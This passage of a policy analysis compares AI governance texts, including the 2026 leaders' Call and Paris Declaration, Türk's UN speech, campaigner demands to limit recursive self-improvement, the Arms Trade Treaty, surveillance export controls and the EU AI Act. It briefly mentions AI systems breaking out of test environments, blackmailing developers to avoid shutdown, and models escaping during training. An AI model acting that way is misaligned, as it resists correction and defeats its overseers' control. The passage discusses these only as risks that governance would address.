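Supporters of a combined treaty expect it to look more legitimate and attract more states than a treaty limited to frontier AI. No large group of governments has yet signed an international text with both kinds of prohibition, so nobody can test this directly. But governments and campaigners signed several statements about AI in the autumn of 2026, and the omissions from those statements provide some indirect evidence.

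### The leaders' call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an appeal he had started with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed it at launch. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

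The leaders made three requests:

- companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation;
- governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation;
- UN member states should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

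The Call contains no prohibition of either kind. If a model crossed a threshold, governments would meet, but the leaders don't say what the thresholds are or whether the meeting could stop anyone from training the model. In their only sentence about how people use AI, the leaders say that people must develop and use it in line with international law. That includes human-rights law, but a government that considers its camera network lawful could sign without changing anything. The Call doesn't mention social scoring, mass surveillance or human rights.

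According to the legitimacy argument, states that train no frontier models will want protection from harms they already know. Yet several such states signed the Call, which offered no use bans. It offered them access to expertise and a promise to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits". For Kenya or Kazakhstan, that may matter more than a ban on social scoring. A ban on mass surveillance might even have deterred some signatories, since governments such as Singapore's and the UAE's rely heavily on public cameras.

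This is only weak evidence against bundling, because signing the Call requires almost nothing of a government. A treaty that let foreign inspectors into data centres would require much more, and governments might want more in return.

The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were not among the signatories at launch. More leaders joined within days.

Seven weeks later, governments and companies agreed on a longer text in Paris. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with a focus on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The developers also agreed to build shutdown mechanisms for models under their control, even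 during training. The declaration cites the September Call but doesn't mention human rights or international law.

The wording on verification was apparently still changing around the time of signing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on the day of signing, says the participants agreed on the urgency of results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version, published a day later, adds verification to that list. Neither specifies what anyone would verify or the level of capability at which a developer would have to stop.

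### Who signed which text

A comparison with the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights shows how far the groups overlap.

| Government | Council of Europe convention | September Call, at launch | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Norway | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Iceland, Moldova | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Finland, Netherlands | Through the EU | Signed | Signed |
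| Germany, Spain | Through the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| France | Through the EU | Did not sign | Signed |
| United Kingdom, Japan | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| United States | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Kenya, Singapore, South Africa | Cannot join yet | Signed | Did not sign |
| China | Cannot join yet | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Canada, Norway and the EU's members show that a government can support both agendas. Eight of the 20 countries at the Call's launch belong to the EU, whose AI Act already bans social scoring, so their leaders had no legal reason to leave that ban out of the Call. They may have thought the ban belonged elsewhere or would deter other signatories.

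Kenya, Singapore and South Africa appear only in the Call's column, but this doesn't show that they oppose a human-rights treaty. They didn't take part in negotiating the convention, so, like China, they can't join it yet.

Signatures also depend on which government is in office. The United States signed the convention in September 2024 under President Biden. Two years later, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to a summary by the campaign group Future of Life Institute, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026).

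### The UN's human rights chief

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, brought the two agendas closer together than any of these governments did. In a speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 (Türk 2026, *HRC 63*), he said he shared the fear of people inside the AI industry that the technology could threaten humanity's survival. He considered a system too powerful if it broke out of its test environment or used blackmail to stop its developers shutting it down. He called for independent verification, closer cooperation on security between companies, and "agreed red lines" among the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains.

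The UN human rights office had previously concentrated on uses of AI. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 report that the office issued under Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner. The report recommended that governments ban AI applications that can't operate in compliance with human-rights law, and suspend the sale and use of high-risk systems. Campaigners for red lines have since drawn on that report.

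Türk's speech shows that a human-rights institution can treat loss of control as part of its work. This is reasonable, since a catastrophe would violate the right to life on an enormous scale. The speech also weakens the objection that rights advocates would see a training limit as a distraction from present harms.

The speech is much weaker evidence for a combined treaty. Türk didn't say what the red lines should be or ask for them to go into one instrument. He raised AI's effects on jobs, democracy and the environment separately, after the red lines. Later, in a passage on repression, he described digital surveillance as an increasingly powerful tool in countries including Angola, Myanmar and Serbia, without proposing a red line against it. In a passage on the war in Ukraine, he supported a use ban on weapons that kill without human involvement, but he didn't connect it with the red lines.

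A week later Türk went further in an open letter. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’: Türk* (2026) reports that he asked the countries that host frontier AI companies to require incident reports, verify AI capabilities and make human-rights due diligence compulsory. Due diligence means a company must look for ways its work could harm people's rights and act on what it finds. He named the United States and China as the countries at the forefront and urged them to align their approaches. In his view, governments should judge AI's risks and its governance mainly by their effect on human rights.

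One law could easily contain all three requirements. But under a due diligence rule, the company itself identifies the harm and chooses a response, so the rule wouldn't necessarily stop it from selling a face-recognition system to the police. The letter combines safety rules with human-rights procedures, but governments would still have to decide which uses to forbid.

Türk also speaks for his office and can't commit any state. According to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*, he won a new four-year term in July 2026 despite opposition from Washington and Moscow. His office's endorsement of a training limit might therefore make the US government trust the limit less, though it might make other governments trust it more.

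### What the campaigners put first

The 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines opened by warning of engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation of children, mass unemployment and "systematic human rights violations".

A year later, two of its three organisers, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, published the *Statement on RSI 2026* with a third group, AI Safety Connect. The statement, dated 24 September 2026, still names systematic human rights violations among the risks. But its first demand is a limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the work of making AI more capable, until developers can do it safely. Companies currently set and judge their own limits. The three groups want governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that independent experts verify.

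They also ask for:

- clear liability, and an independent authority that can make developers show their most capable systems are safe, even if only the company's staff use them;
- auditors who choose the scope of their tests and can publish the results;
- public reports on serious incidents, and an international response that includes ways to shut systems down.

Social scoring and mass surveillance, both examples in the 2025 campaign, don't appear.

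The groups favor this order because governments need time to deal with all the risks, including human-rights violations, and AI already "advances faster than institutions can respond". A limit on self-improvement would keep institutions from falling further behind. On this view, a capability prohibition helps the human-rights agenda even in a treaty with no use bans.

The argument is strongest for harms that depend on future systems, such as manipulation by models more persuasive than any human. It is much weaker for harms that existing systems can cause, such as police identifying a protester with a small, old model. Time also helps only if somebody uses it to write the use bans, and the groups don't ask governments in their statement to start on them. They do say that their list covers only the most urgent priorities.

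By 28 September, 22 organisations had signed. One, Youth for Privacy, has a human-rights issue in its name, and most of the others work on AI safety or AI governance. Large human-rights organisations such as Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch had not signed. The short time for collecting signatures may partly explain this, but a narrower demand probably also appeals to fewer kinds of organisations.

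Other safety campaigners have set the same priority. *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement* (Brakel, 2026) is the Future of Life Institute's response to the leaders' Call. Aguirre, the institute's president, wants every country to halt the development of self-improving AI, license AI companies and bar those that fail basic safety requirements from its market. Governments could start on these measures without a treaty.

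AI Safety Connect also signed the Paris Declaration, according to the Canadian version. Its support for a text that omits human rights suggests that campaigners will back a safety agreement on its own when governments offer one, though it doesn't imply hostility to human rights. Such an agreement may therefore not need use bans to win campaigners' support.

Two texts from March 2026 have broader alliances behind them. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is about keeping humans in charge of AI, has endorsements from American trade unions, Christian and interfaith groups, safety campaigns such as ControlAI and Pause AI, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the rights-focused group where Hickok and colleagues work. Former presidents and prime ministers signed The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026) alongside AI scientists. The signatories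 included Mary Robinson, a former UN human rights chief, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who warns about loss of control.

These alliances are evidence that a broad message appeals to a wide public. But an endorsement of human control over AI doesn't show whether a teachers' union would support data-centre inspections, or whether Pause AI would give up a training limit to save a ban on surveillance.

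### Rights clauses in the UN cybercrime convention

The UN Convention against Cybercrime provides some evidence of what happens to human rights in a security treaty. Russia promoted the treaty, and in 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start work on it. Many Western governments voted against, partly because they feared that repressive states would use it to pursue critics. They then joined the talks and pressed for safeguards.

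Under Article 6, nothing in the convention permits governments to suppress human rights, including freedom of expression, conscience, religion and peaceful assembly. In the final session, in August 2024, Iran called a vote on deleting that paragraph. The proposal lost by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions. Russia and India voted with Iran. Iran also failed to remove other safeguards, including one that lets a government refuse to help with an investigation if it has good reason to think the aim is to punish someone for their religion, ethnic origin or political opinions.

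The losing side didn't block the treaty, and the committee approved the whole text by consensus. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote in December 2024. When it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, it drew more than 60 signatories, including Russia and China as well as the United Kingdom and the European Union. The United States did not sign there. The treaty needs 40 ratifications to enter into force.

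A large majority of states will defend rights clauses in a security treaty, and some states that dislike those clauses will still sign. This suggests that an AI treaty could include modest protections, such as limits on what inspectors do with personal data.

The convention is a less encouraging precedent for use bans. Article 6 restricts how governments may interpret the convention, and each can maintain that its own policing already respects human rights. A rule against tracking protesters with AI would name the practice, so a government would find it harder to sign the treaty and continue the tracking. Russia could easily accept a clause like Article 6, but that is very little evidence that it would accept a ban on a specific practice.

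The human-rights clauses also didn't persuade critics that the treaty was legitimate. The convention requires governments to help each other collect electronic evidence of any serious crime, which it defines as one punishable by at least four years in prison. In some countries that includes peaceful criticism of the government. Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, opposed the convention even with the safeguards because many of them depend on national law. A limit on AI training that gave the police new powers to search and interrogate would face the same criticism, and adding one sentence about human rights probably wouldn't resolve it.

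### The United States and China

The United States hosts most of the companies a training limit would restrict. Its government rejects international control of AI but has begun to accept some of the same measures at home. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

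The accord's outside auditors resemble the independent evaluation that the September Call requested eight days earlier, but the two texts differ on who supervises them. An American company could satisfy the same auditor under either text, but the accord gives no foreign government a right to see the results.

China's stated position is closer to the Call's. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) says that AI should always remain under human control and that governments should test systems according to their level of risk. It also calls for respect for national sovereignty and opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. In 2025 China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. It accepted UNESCO's non-binding statement against social scoring and mass surveillance but has not supported a binding international ban on either.

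*The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the two governments discussed AI during Xi Jinping's three-day visit to the White House in September. If those talks produced a limit on dangerous systems, it would almost certainly leave out surveillance, because China would refuse to let outsiders judge its policing and the Trump administration has shown no interest in a global body that could do so. The US and China, whose participation a training limit needs most, are therefore the states least likely to want use bans attached to it.

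### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

Supporters of a broad coalition can reply that its members don't need the same motives. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made this case in *Bridging the gap* (2021), when AI policy researchers seemed divided between those worried about present harms and those worried about advanced future systems. Stix and Maas argued that the two groups could cooperate on selected policies through what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an "incompletely theorised agreement", in which people settle on a practical measure without resolving their deeper disagreement.

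The 2026 statements by governments, companies and campaigners overlap most on measures that people can support for different reasons, such as independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. For example, a human-rights lawyer may want auditors to look for discrimination, while a safety researcher may want them to test whether a model can copy itself. Both can support a law that gives auditors access to the model.

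There is a respectable precedent for agreeing on rules without agreeing on the reasons for them. In the 1940s the philosopher Jacques Maritain described how supporters of opposed ideologies had done this with a list of human rights.

The objection is that a vague phrase can hide a disagreement about conduct as well as one about reasons. For example, a safety researcher takes "AI must remain under human control" to rule out a model that nobody can switch off, while a privacy campaigner may take it to mean that the public should control how the state uses AI. But a police force that tracks protesters with face recognition has its AI under complete human control. All three could endorse the sentence, but they would disagree when somebody tried to apply it to the cameras.

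Hickok and colleagues welcome the UN scientific panel's preliminary report for its evidence of human-rights violations, harm to women and children, and weakened democratic institutions. They don't mention its warning that developers may lose control of highly autonomous systems, which a safety campaigner reading the same report would probably mention first.

Stix and Maas's approach can help with audits, incident reports and whistleblowers, because people with different aims want the same measures. It can't produce a ban on mass surveillance from governments that want to keep using it, because they disagree with the campaigners about the measure itself.

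Drafters could still write a vague principle now and hope that later negotiators make it precise. This worked for human rights, but slowly. The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and the two covenants that made most of it binding didn't enter into force until 1976.

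## The Arms Trade Treaty and export controls on surveillance technology

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, is a security treaty with human-rights rules that can stop a government from exporting weapons. Governments may still make tanks and rifles and use them at home, but before a party allows weapons to be exported, it must consider whether the buyer would use them to abuse people. Some governments apply a similar test to exports of spyware and phone-tapping equipment.

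A test at the point of transfer binds the government of the country that sells surveillance equipment, whereas a use ban on mass surveillance binds the government whose police carry it out.

### One sale, step by step

The United Nations *Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) covers eight categories of weapon, from battle tanks to small arms, and applies the same tests to their ammunition and parts. Suppose a company in a country bound by the treaty wants to sell 60 armoured combat vehicles to another country's interior ministry. The ministry is fighting armed smugglers on the border, but last year its police fired on a protest in the capital and killed 40 people.

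The exporting government starts with the absolute prohibitions in Article 6. It must refuse if the sale would break a UN arms embargo or another treaty it has joined. It must also refuse if it knows, when it decides, that the buyer would use the vehicles for genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. No embargo applies here. Shooting protesters in peacetime is not a war crime, and it is a crime against humanity only as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Officials fear, but don't know, that the police will shoot protesters again, so Article 6 doesn't stop the sale.

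The licensing office can't protect itself by not seeking information. The campaign coalition Control Arms points out in its 2026 guidance that the treaty binds the state as a whole, so officials should collect whatever any part of the government could reasonably find out, including from UN investigations.

Article 7 then requires officials to assess whether the vehicles would contribute to peace and security or undermine them, and whether the buyer could use them to "commit or facilitate" a serious violation of human-rights law. *Interpreting the Arms Trade Treaty*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, describes "serious" as a fairly low threshold and "facilitate" as including uses one or more steps removed from the abuse. On that reading, driving riflemen to the square would count even if nobody fired from a vehicle. Officials must also consider terrorism, organised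 crime, violence against women and children, and the risk that someone diverts the vehicles to another user.

The government then has to consider measures that could reduce the risk. It might deliver the vehicles only to the border force and get the buyer to agree to regular checks on where they are. Suppose officials put the chance of serious abuse at 60% without these measures and 30% with them.

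Finally, the government must refuse if it still finds an "overriding" risk, a word the treaty doesn't define. Switzerland and Liechtenstein have declared that they will refuse an export if the harm is more likely than not, so they would allow this one at 30%. New Zealand takes "overriding" to mean "substantial", and a 30% chance that the police will kill people could well be substantial. Other governments might weigh the danger to protesters against the benefit to border security. *Prohibitions and Export Assessment*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, found that exporters' criteria on human rights are similar or nearly identical, while their approaches to peace and security vary widely. Two governments that agree on the danger to protesters could therefore still reach different decisions on the sale.

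The exporting government estimates the risk and decides how to interpret the treaty, and no treaty body can overrule it. If police use exported vehicles against a crowd a year later, the treaty only encourages the exporter to reassess the licence.

### How the treaty passed without consensus

The final negotiations, in March 2013, required unanimous approval. The United States had asked for this condition, according to DW's *UN Arms Trade Treaty stalls*. Iran, North Korea and Syria, all under some form of UN arms sanctions at the time, refused to agree. Fox News' *Iran, North Korea and Syria block UN arms trade treaty* reports that Mexico proposed adopting the text anyway because nobody had defined "consensus", and that the Russian delegation objected to "a manipulation of consensus".

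Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, where three states could not block it. On 2 April 2013 the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Angola and Cape Verde then said they had meant to vote in favour, so the intended result was 156 to 3, with 22 abstentions, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Treaty Status*. China and Russia abstained.

Supporters of a combined AI treaty could use the same route if a few governments objected to its use bans, though each government would still decide whether to join. The Arms Trade Treaty had 118 parties on 26 August 2026, according to *Status of Participation*, Solmirano's (2026) report for the treaty's secretariat. Another 25 states had signed without ratifying, and 52 had neither signed nor joined.

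Several of the largest arms exporters are not parties to the Arms Trade Treaty. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026), a fact sheet from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, gives the United States 42% of the world's exports of major arms in 2021–25, Russia 6.8%, Israel 4.4% and Türkiye 1.8%. Together these four non-parties supplied 55%. The United States signed the treaty in 2013, but President Trump renounced the signature in 2019. In October 2026 a Russian diplomat announced that Russia did not plan to join the treaty or take part in its official events, according to the state broadcaster RT's *Россия отказалась присоединяться к Международному договору о торговле оружием* (2026).

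France, Germany, China, Italy and the United Kingdom, which together supplied about 30% of arms exports, are all parties to the treaty. China joined in 2020. The Heritage Foundation's *How Progressives Enable China’s Exploitation of the Arms Trade Treaty* argues that China joined to save face, that it has continued to arm repressive governments, and that the treaty has hampered only Western democracies. Even if that is right about China's motives, China still accepted a human-rights test in a security treaty. But China applies that test itself, to its customers, which is very different from letting foreigners judge its own police.

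### Whether exports have changed

The treaty has increased reporting. Costa and Holtom (2026), in *Arms Trade Treaty reporting on small arms transfers*, found that 58 parties reported their small-arms trade in the first year of reporting, compared with 23 states that gave such information to an older, voluntary UN register. The number of parties reporting had reached 77 by 2025. However, the number that kept their reports from the public rose from four for 2015 to 24 for 2024. Governments don't have to report refusals. By late August 2026, only 61% of the parties due to report on 2025 had done so, according to Nijs (2026), in *Status of Reporting*.

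It is much less certain whether fewer weapons reach abusive governments. In *Arms exports and human rights* (Social Europe, 2023), the researcher Chiara Bonaiuti combined SIPRI's export data with ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation that classes countries as free, partly free or not free. The table gives the share of each exporter's major arms that went to countries rated not free.

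| Exporter | 1990–2000 | 2010–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 26.9% | 57.3% |
| France | 28.8% | 50.0% |
| Italy | 3.1% | 36.4% |
| Sweden | 4.0% | 34.5% |
| Germany | 2.6% | 26.2% |

Bonaiuti points out that Italy, Sweden and Germany have traditionally had stricter laws and send a smaller share to such countries, which might mean that strict laws work. But the gap already existed in the 1990s, and these three exporters' shares have since risen the fastest. Some of the rise is because Freedom House has rated more countries not free since 2006 and wars have increased demand. The measure is also rough, because it includes weapons that are of little use against protesters, such as air-defence missiles.

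Throughout 2004–2021, EU exports as a whole went to countries rated not free less often than the world's exports did. Erickson studied EU transfers from 1990 to 2010, found that practice often departed from policy, and argued that national priorities or material interests could override common EU rules.

None of this isolates the treaty's own effect. A simple comparison of parties with non-parties wouldn't either, because governments that already respected human rights, at home and in their arms sales, were the most likely to ratify. There is better evidence on embargoes, which already bind exporters and which Article 6 also requires them to obey. One statistical analysis of small-arms exports between 9,275 pairs of countries estimated that an EU embargo cut exports to its target by 37%, while UN embargoes had no statistically significant effect. That favours a plain prohibition, at least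 when the governments that adopt it also enforce it.

Governments make so many licensing decisions that it is difficult to examine each one closely. EU governments issued more than 31,000 arms export licences in 2024, well over a hundred every working day, worth nearly €316 billion in total, according to The Brussels Times' *EU arms export rules face scrutiny as global conflicts sustain illicit trade* (2026). The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, complains that far too many parties apply the treaty weakly or inconsistently and that the treaty has no mechanism to hold them to account. At their annual conferences, the parties have mostly discussed guidance and hypothetical cases, and rarely actual exports.

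### What courts have done

National courts have partly filled the gap. Impakter's *UN Arms Trade Treaty's Difficult First Decade* credits the treaty with strengthening legal challenges to arms exports, and cites the Campaign Against Arms Trade's case over British sales to Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen. In June 2019 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that ministers had acted unlawfully by not trying to decide whether earlier Saudi air strikes had broken the laws of war. The government stopped issuing new licences, reviewed the strikes, and concluded in July 2020 that any violations were isolated incidents. It then resumed licensing, and a second challenge failed in 2023, leaving the campaign with a better licensing procedure and a pause of about a year in new licences.

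Two later Dutch rulings concerned parts for the F-35 fighter aircraft, which Israel was using in Gaza. In February 2024 an appeal court gave the government seven days to stop exporting the parts to Israel, because of a clear risk of serious violations of the laws of war. In October 2025 the Supreme Court held that the appeal court should not have imposed the ban itself. It gave the government six weeks to reassess the licence and kept the ban in place until then.

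The British government had accepted that a similar risk existed and suspended about 30 other licences in September 2024. It kept supplying F-35 parts to an international pool that Israel could draw from, because it thought interrupting the pool would endanger NATO and international security. The High Court refused to intervene in June 2025.

These cases were mostly about the laws of war, and they involved national and EU criteria as well as the treaty, so they are only indirect evidence about human-rights tests. But they show what can happen when one rule covers both security and the protection of people. The British government accepted the danger to civilians and then decided that its military alliance mattered more. An AI treaty that required governments to weigh the harms of surveillance against national security would encourage them to put security first in the same way.

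### Controls on surveillance technology

None of the Arms Trade Treaty's eight categories covers spyware or face-recognition software. The main international list of sensitive technology comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate controls on arms and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The arrangement isn't a treaty. Its members agree on the list by consensus, and each decides which exports to license. Russia is a member, but China and Israel are not.

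In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added two kinds of surveillance technology to its export control list. One entry covers equipment and software for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software", which secretly gets past a device's defences to extract data or change how the device runs. The other covers systems that monitor traffic on large internet networks, but only if a system meets all of several conditions, including that it analyses and indexes the content passing through the network, searches it for details such as a person's name or phone number, and maps that person's contacts.

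The entry on intrusion software had the opposite problem. When the United States proposed rules to apply it in 2015, security researchers protested that they would need licences to tell colleagues abroad about dangerous flaws. The members wrote exemptions for such work in 2017, and the American rules did not take effect until 2022. The sample capability clause against hacking agents had the same problem.

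A Wassenaar listing means that exporters need a licence, but it doesn't oblige officials to refuse one on human-rights grounds. The EU's dual-use regulation, in force since September 2021, goes further by requiring licensing authorities to consider human rights. Article 5 also extends control to unlisted cyber-surveillance items, meaning those specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information or telecommunication systems.

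Article 5 can lead to a licence requirement for an unlisted product in two ways. Officials may inform a company that its product may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war, and the company then needs a licence. If the company learns this from its own checks on the customer, it must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. Like the general purpose criterion for chemical weapons, this rule can cover new products. But the duty to report depends on what the exporter is aware of, so a company that checks carelessly may find nothing to report.

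The definition leaves out much of the surveillance discussed so far. Under the European Commission's 2024 guidance, cameras that film people in public places are not cyber-surveillance items because they don't collect data from information or telecommunication systems, but face-recognition software that searches stored video might be. A European company could therefore need an export licence for the software in a city's surveillance network but not for the cameras.

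The United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway announced the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative in December 2021 to spread such tests. About two dozen governments endorsed its code of conduct in 2023, promising to use export controls to keep technology from people who would use it for serious human-rights abuses. The code is voluntary, and China, Russia and Israel have not endorsed it.

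Governments appear to refuse few licences to export surveillance technology. In 2017 journalists working with the Dutch news site De Correspondent collected figures from those EU governments that would release them. Since 2014 these governments had approved 317 applications and refused 14, or about 4%. Companies may not apply when they expect a refusal, so the low rate doesn't prove that officials were careless, and counting refusals can't show how well the controls work.

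Export controls on spyware have failed in several known cases, in most of which officials had approved the sales. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015 and withdrew it in 2016, after leaked files had exposed the company's dealings with repressive governments such as Sudan's. Greece admitted in 2022 that it had licensed the export of the spyware Predator to Madagascar after the EU's new regulation took effect. German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group in 2023 with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. Israel's defence ministry licensed foreign sales of Pegasus, which several governments used against journalists and opposition politicians.

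### Chips, model weights and hosted access

A transfer test for AI could copy the two main steps of the Arms Trade Treaty. For example:

> A party shall not authorise the export of AI chips to any site that the treaty's inspectors cannot enter. Before it authorises any other export of chips or model weights, or access to a hosted model, it shall assess whether the recipient could use them for mass surveillance, and shall refuse if a substantial risk remains.

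The first sentence supports a training limit and the second supports a use ban. The same licensing office would handle both, which is an advantage of this design over separate systems. The design also avoids the word "overriding" and doesn't let the exporter weigh its own security interests against the risk.

Suppose a state-owned cloud company orders 10,000 AI chips for a data centre open to inspectors, in a country whose police track protesters. The order passes the first test, but the second is harder because the police might need only three chips for face recognition, as in the earlier example. Refusing the order would deny computing to universities and hospitals to keep 0.03% of it from the police, who could probably find three chips elsewhere. A condition that forbids renting to the security services would be more proportionate. Monitoring could confirm that the chips stayed in the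 data centre, but not who was using them. Chip controls are therefore a good way to enforce a training limit but do little to stop surveillance, unless it relies on very large models.

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are harder to control. A company that sends them abroad can't recall them, and the recipient can copy them in minutes. Any mitigation therefore has to happen before the transfer. The company could remove an ability that the buyer doesn't need, but the buyer might restore it with further training. If the company publishes the weights, there is no customer to assess, which is why export controls usually exempt published software. In January 2025 the United States introduced a licence requirement for the weights of the most powerful models, mainly on security grounds, but exempted published ones. It announced in May that it would drop the rule. A rule that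 covered published weights would have to forbid publication, which would make it a capability prohibition rather than a test of the buyer.

With hosted access, the customer sends requests to a model that stays on the provider's computers. Lawyers disagree about when this counts as an export, since the customer never receives the software, so the treaty would have to cover hosted access explicitly. Hosted access otherwise suits a human-rights test better than any weapon does, because the provider can withdraw the service. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit in Israel's defence ministry, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store intercepted phone calls of Palestinians. Microsoft relied on its own business records and did not read the customer's data. A treaty could require governments to review such access every year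 and whenever serious evidence of abuse appears, whereas the Arms Trade Treaty only encourages them to reassess exports they have approved. But journalists brought the Microsoft case to light, and a provider trying to find abuse without such help might have to read its customers' private data.

### Systems that never cross a border

Export controls don't apply when police buy cameras and matching software from a company in their own country and run them on chips they already own. Nothing is exported, so no licensing office considers the effect on the people being watched. The Arms Trade Treaty has the same limit. *UN Votes to Adopt Arms Trade Treaty* (Northeastern University School of Law, 2013) notes that the treaty doesn't regulate the domestic arms trade or weapons that a state sends abroad for its own use. The treaty's preamble also reaffirms each state's right to control arms exclusively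 within its territory.

This gap is larger for AI than for weapons, because many states import their tanks, but a small team can build a usable face-recognition system from published software. It is largest in the United States and China, which make their own surveillance technology. The transfer test would also not cover a developer that trained a dangerous model domestically, on chips it already had, and never released it.

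The gap helps explain why governments accept such tests. An exporting country gives up some sales, but its own police are unaffected. A ban on mass surveillance would require its government to change how it treats its own residents. Negotiators who could not get that ban might still get a transfer test, which could protect people in countries that depend on foreign suppliers if all the main suppliers joined. If only some did, a refused buyer could turn to the others.

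## The EU AI Act as a law that contains both

The European Union's AI Act covers both subjects in one law, banning certain practices in one chapter and regulating the most capable AI models in another. It is only a partial model for a combined treaty, because its rules on AI models impose duties but don't prohibit any capability. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies directly in the 27 member states. In July 2026 the EU amended it through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text.

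### The banned practices

Article 5 originally contained eight bans, and the omnibus added two. Together they cover:

- harmful manipulation, and harmful exploitation of people's age, disability or poverty;
- social scoring;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits;
- building face-recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
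- inferring people's emotions at work or in education;
- using biometric data to work out someone's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation;
- live face recognition, and similar identification, by police in public places;
- generating sexual images of real people without their consent, and generating child sexual abuse material.

Several of these bans are narrower than they sound. The ban on social scoring applies to companies as well as governments, but only if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to the person's conduct, or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. A housing office that moved tenants with unpaid rent to the end of a waiting list could argue that this was justified, proportionate, and based on data from a related setting.

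The police have the most detailed exception. They may use live identification only when strictly necessary to find missing people or victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. The member state must first pass a law allowing it. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, although in an emergency the police may start immediately and apply within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop and delete the results.

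The ban doesn't cover searches of old recordings. The Act counts identification after a short delay as live, so police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes, but they may run yesterday's video through the same software. The Act will generally require approval for such searches only from December 2027, when its rules on high-risk systems start to apply.

The two new bans have applied since 2 December 2026. They cover systems intended to produce the forbidden material, and also systems that foreseeably produce it because the provider has no adequate safeguards. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the omnibus itself, explains that providers may still develop the technical ability. They may not release it unprotected. A treaty could use the same wording for a more dangerous ability:

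> No one shall release an AI system that can foreseeably and repeatedly help a user build a biological weapon, unless adequate safeguards reliably prevent it.

This would be a conditional capability prohibition, and it would fit easily in a list beside social scoring. But it would apply only from release, so it wouldn't help if a model escaped during training. Adequacy would also be harder to judge, because nobody can safely test a weapon recipe by following it, whereas a regulator can test an image generator by asking for a forbidden picture.

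### Duties on the most capable models

The Act's chapter on general-purpose models covers models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Every provider must document its model and publish a summary of the training data. Providers have additional duties for models with "systemic risk", a category based on capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Article 51, EU AI Act* presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

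That threshold is ten times the ceiling in the MIRI draft, and crossing it has a much milder consequence. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, it should consider factors such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A developer that stays below the threshold by training more efficiently may therefore still be subject to the duties.

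The definition has a drawback for preventing catastrophe, because it compares a model with the most advanced models. A model that could help build a weapon in 2026 would be just as dangerous in 2029, but by then it might be far behind them. The FLOP presumption partly solves this, since it doesn't depend on what other models can do.

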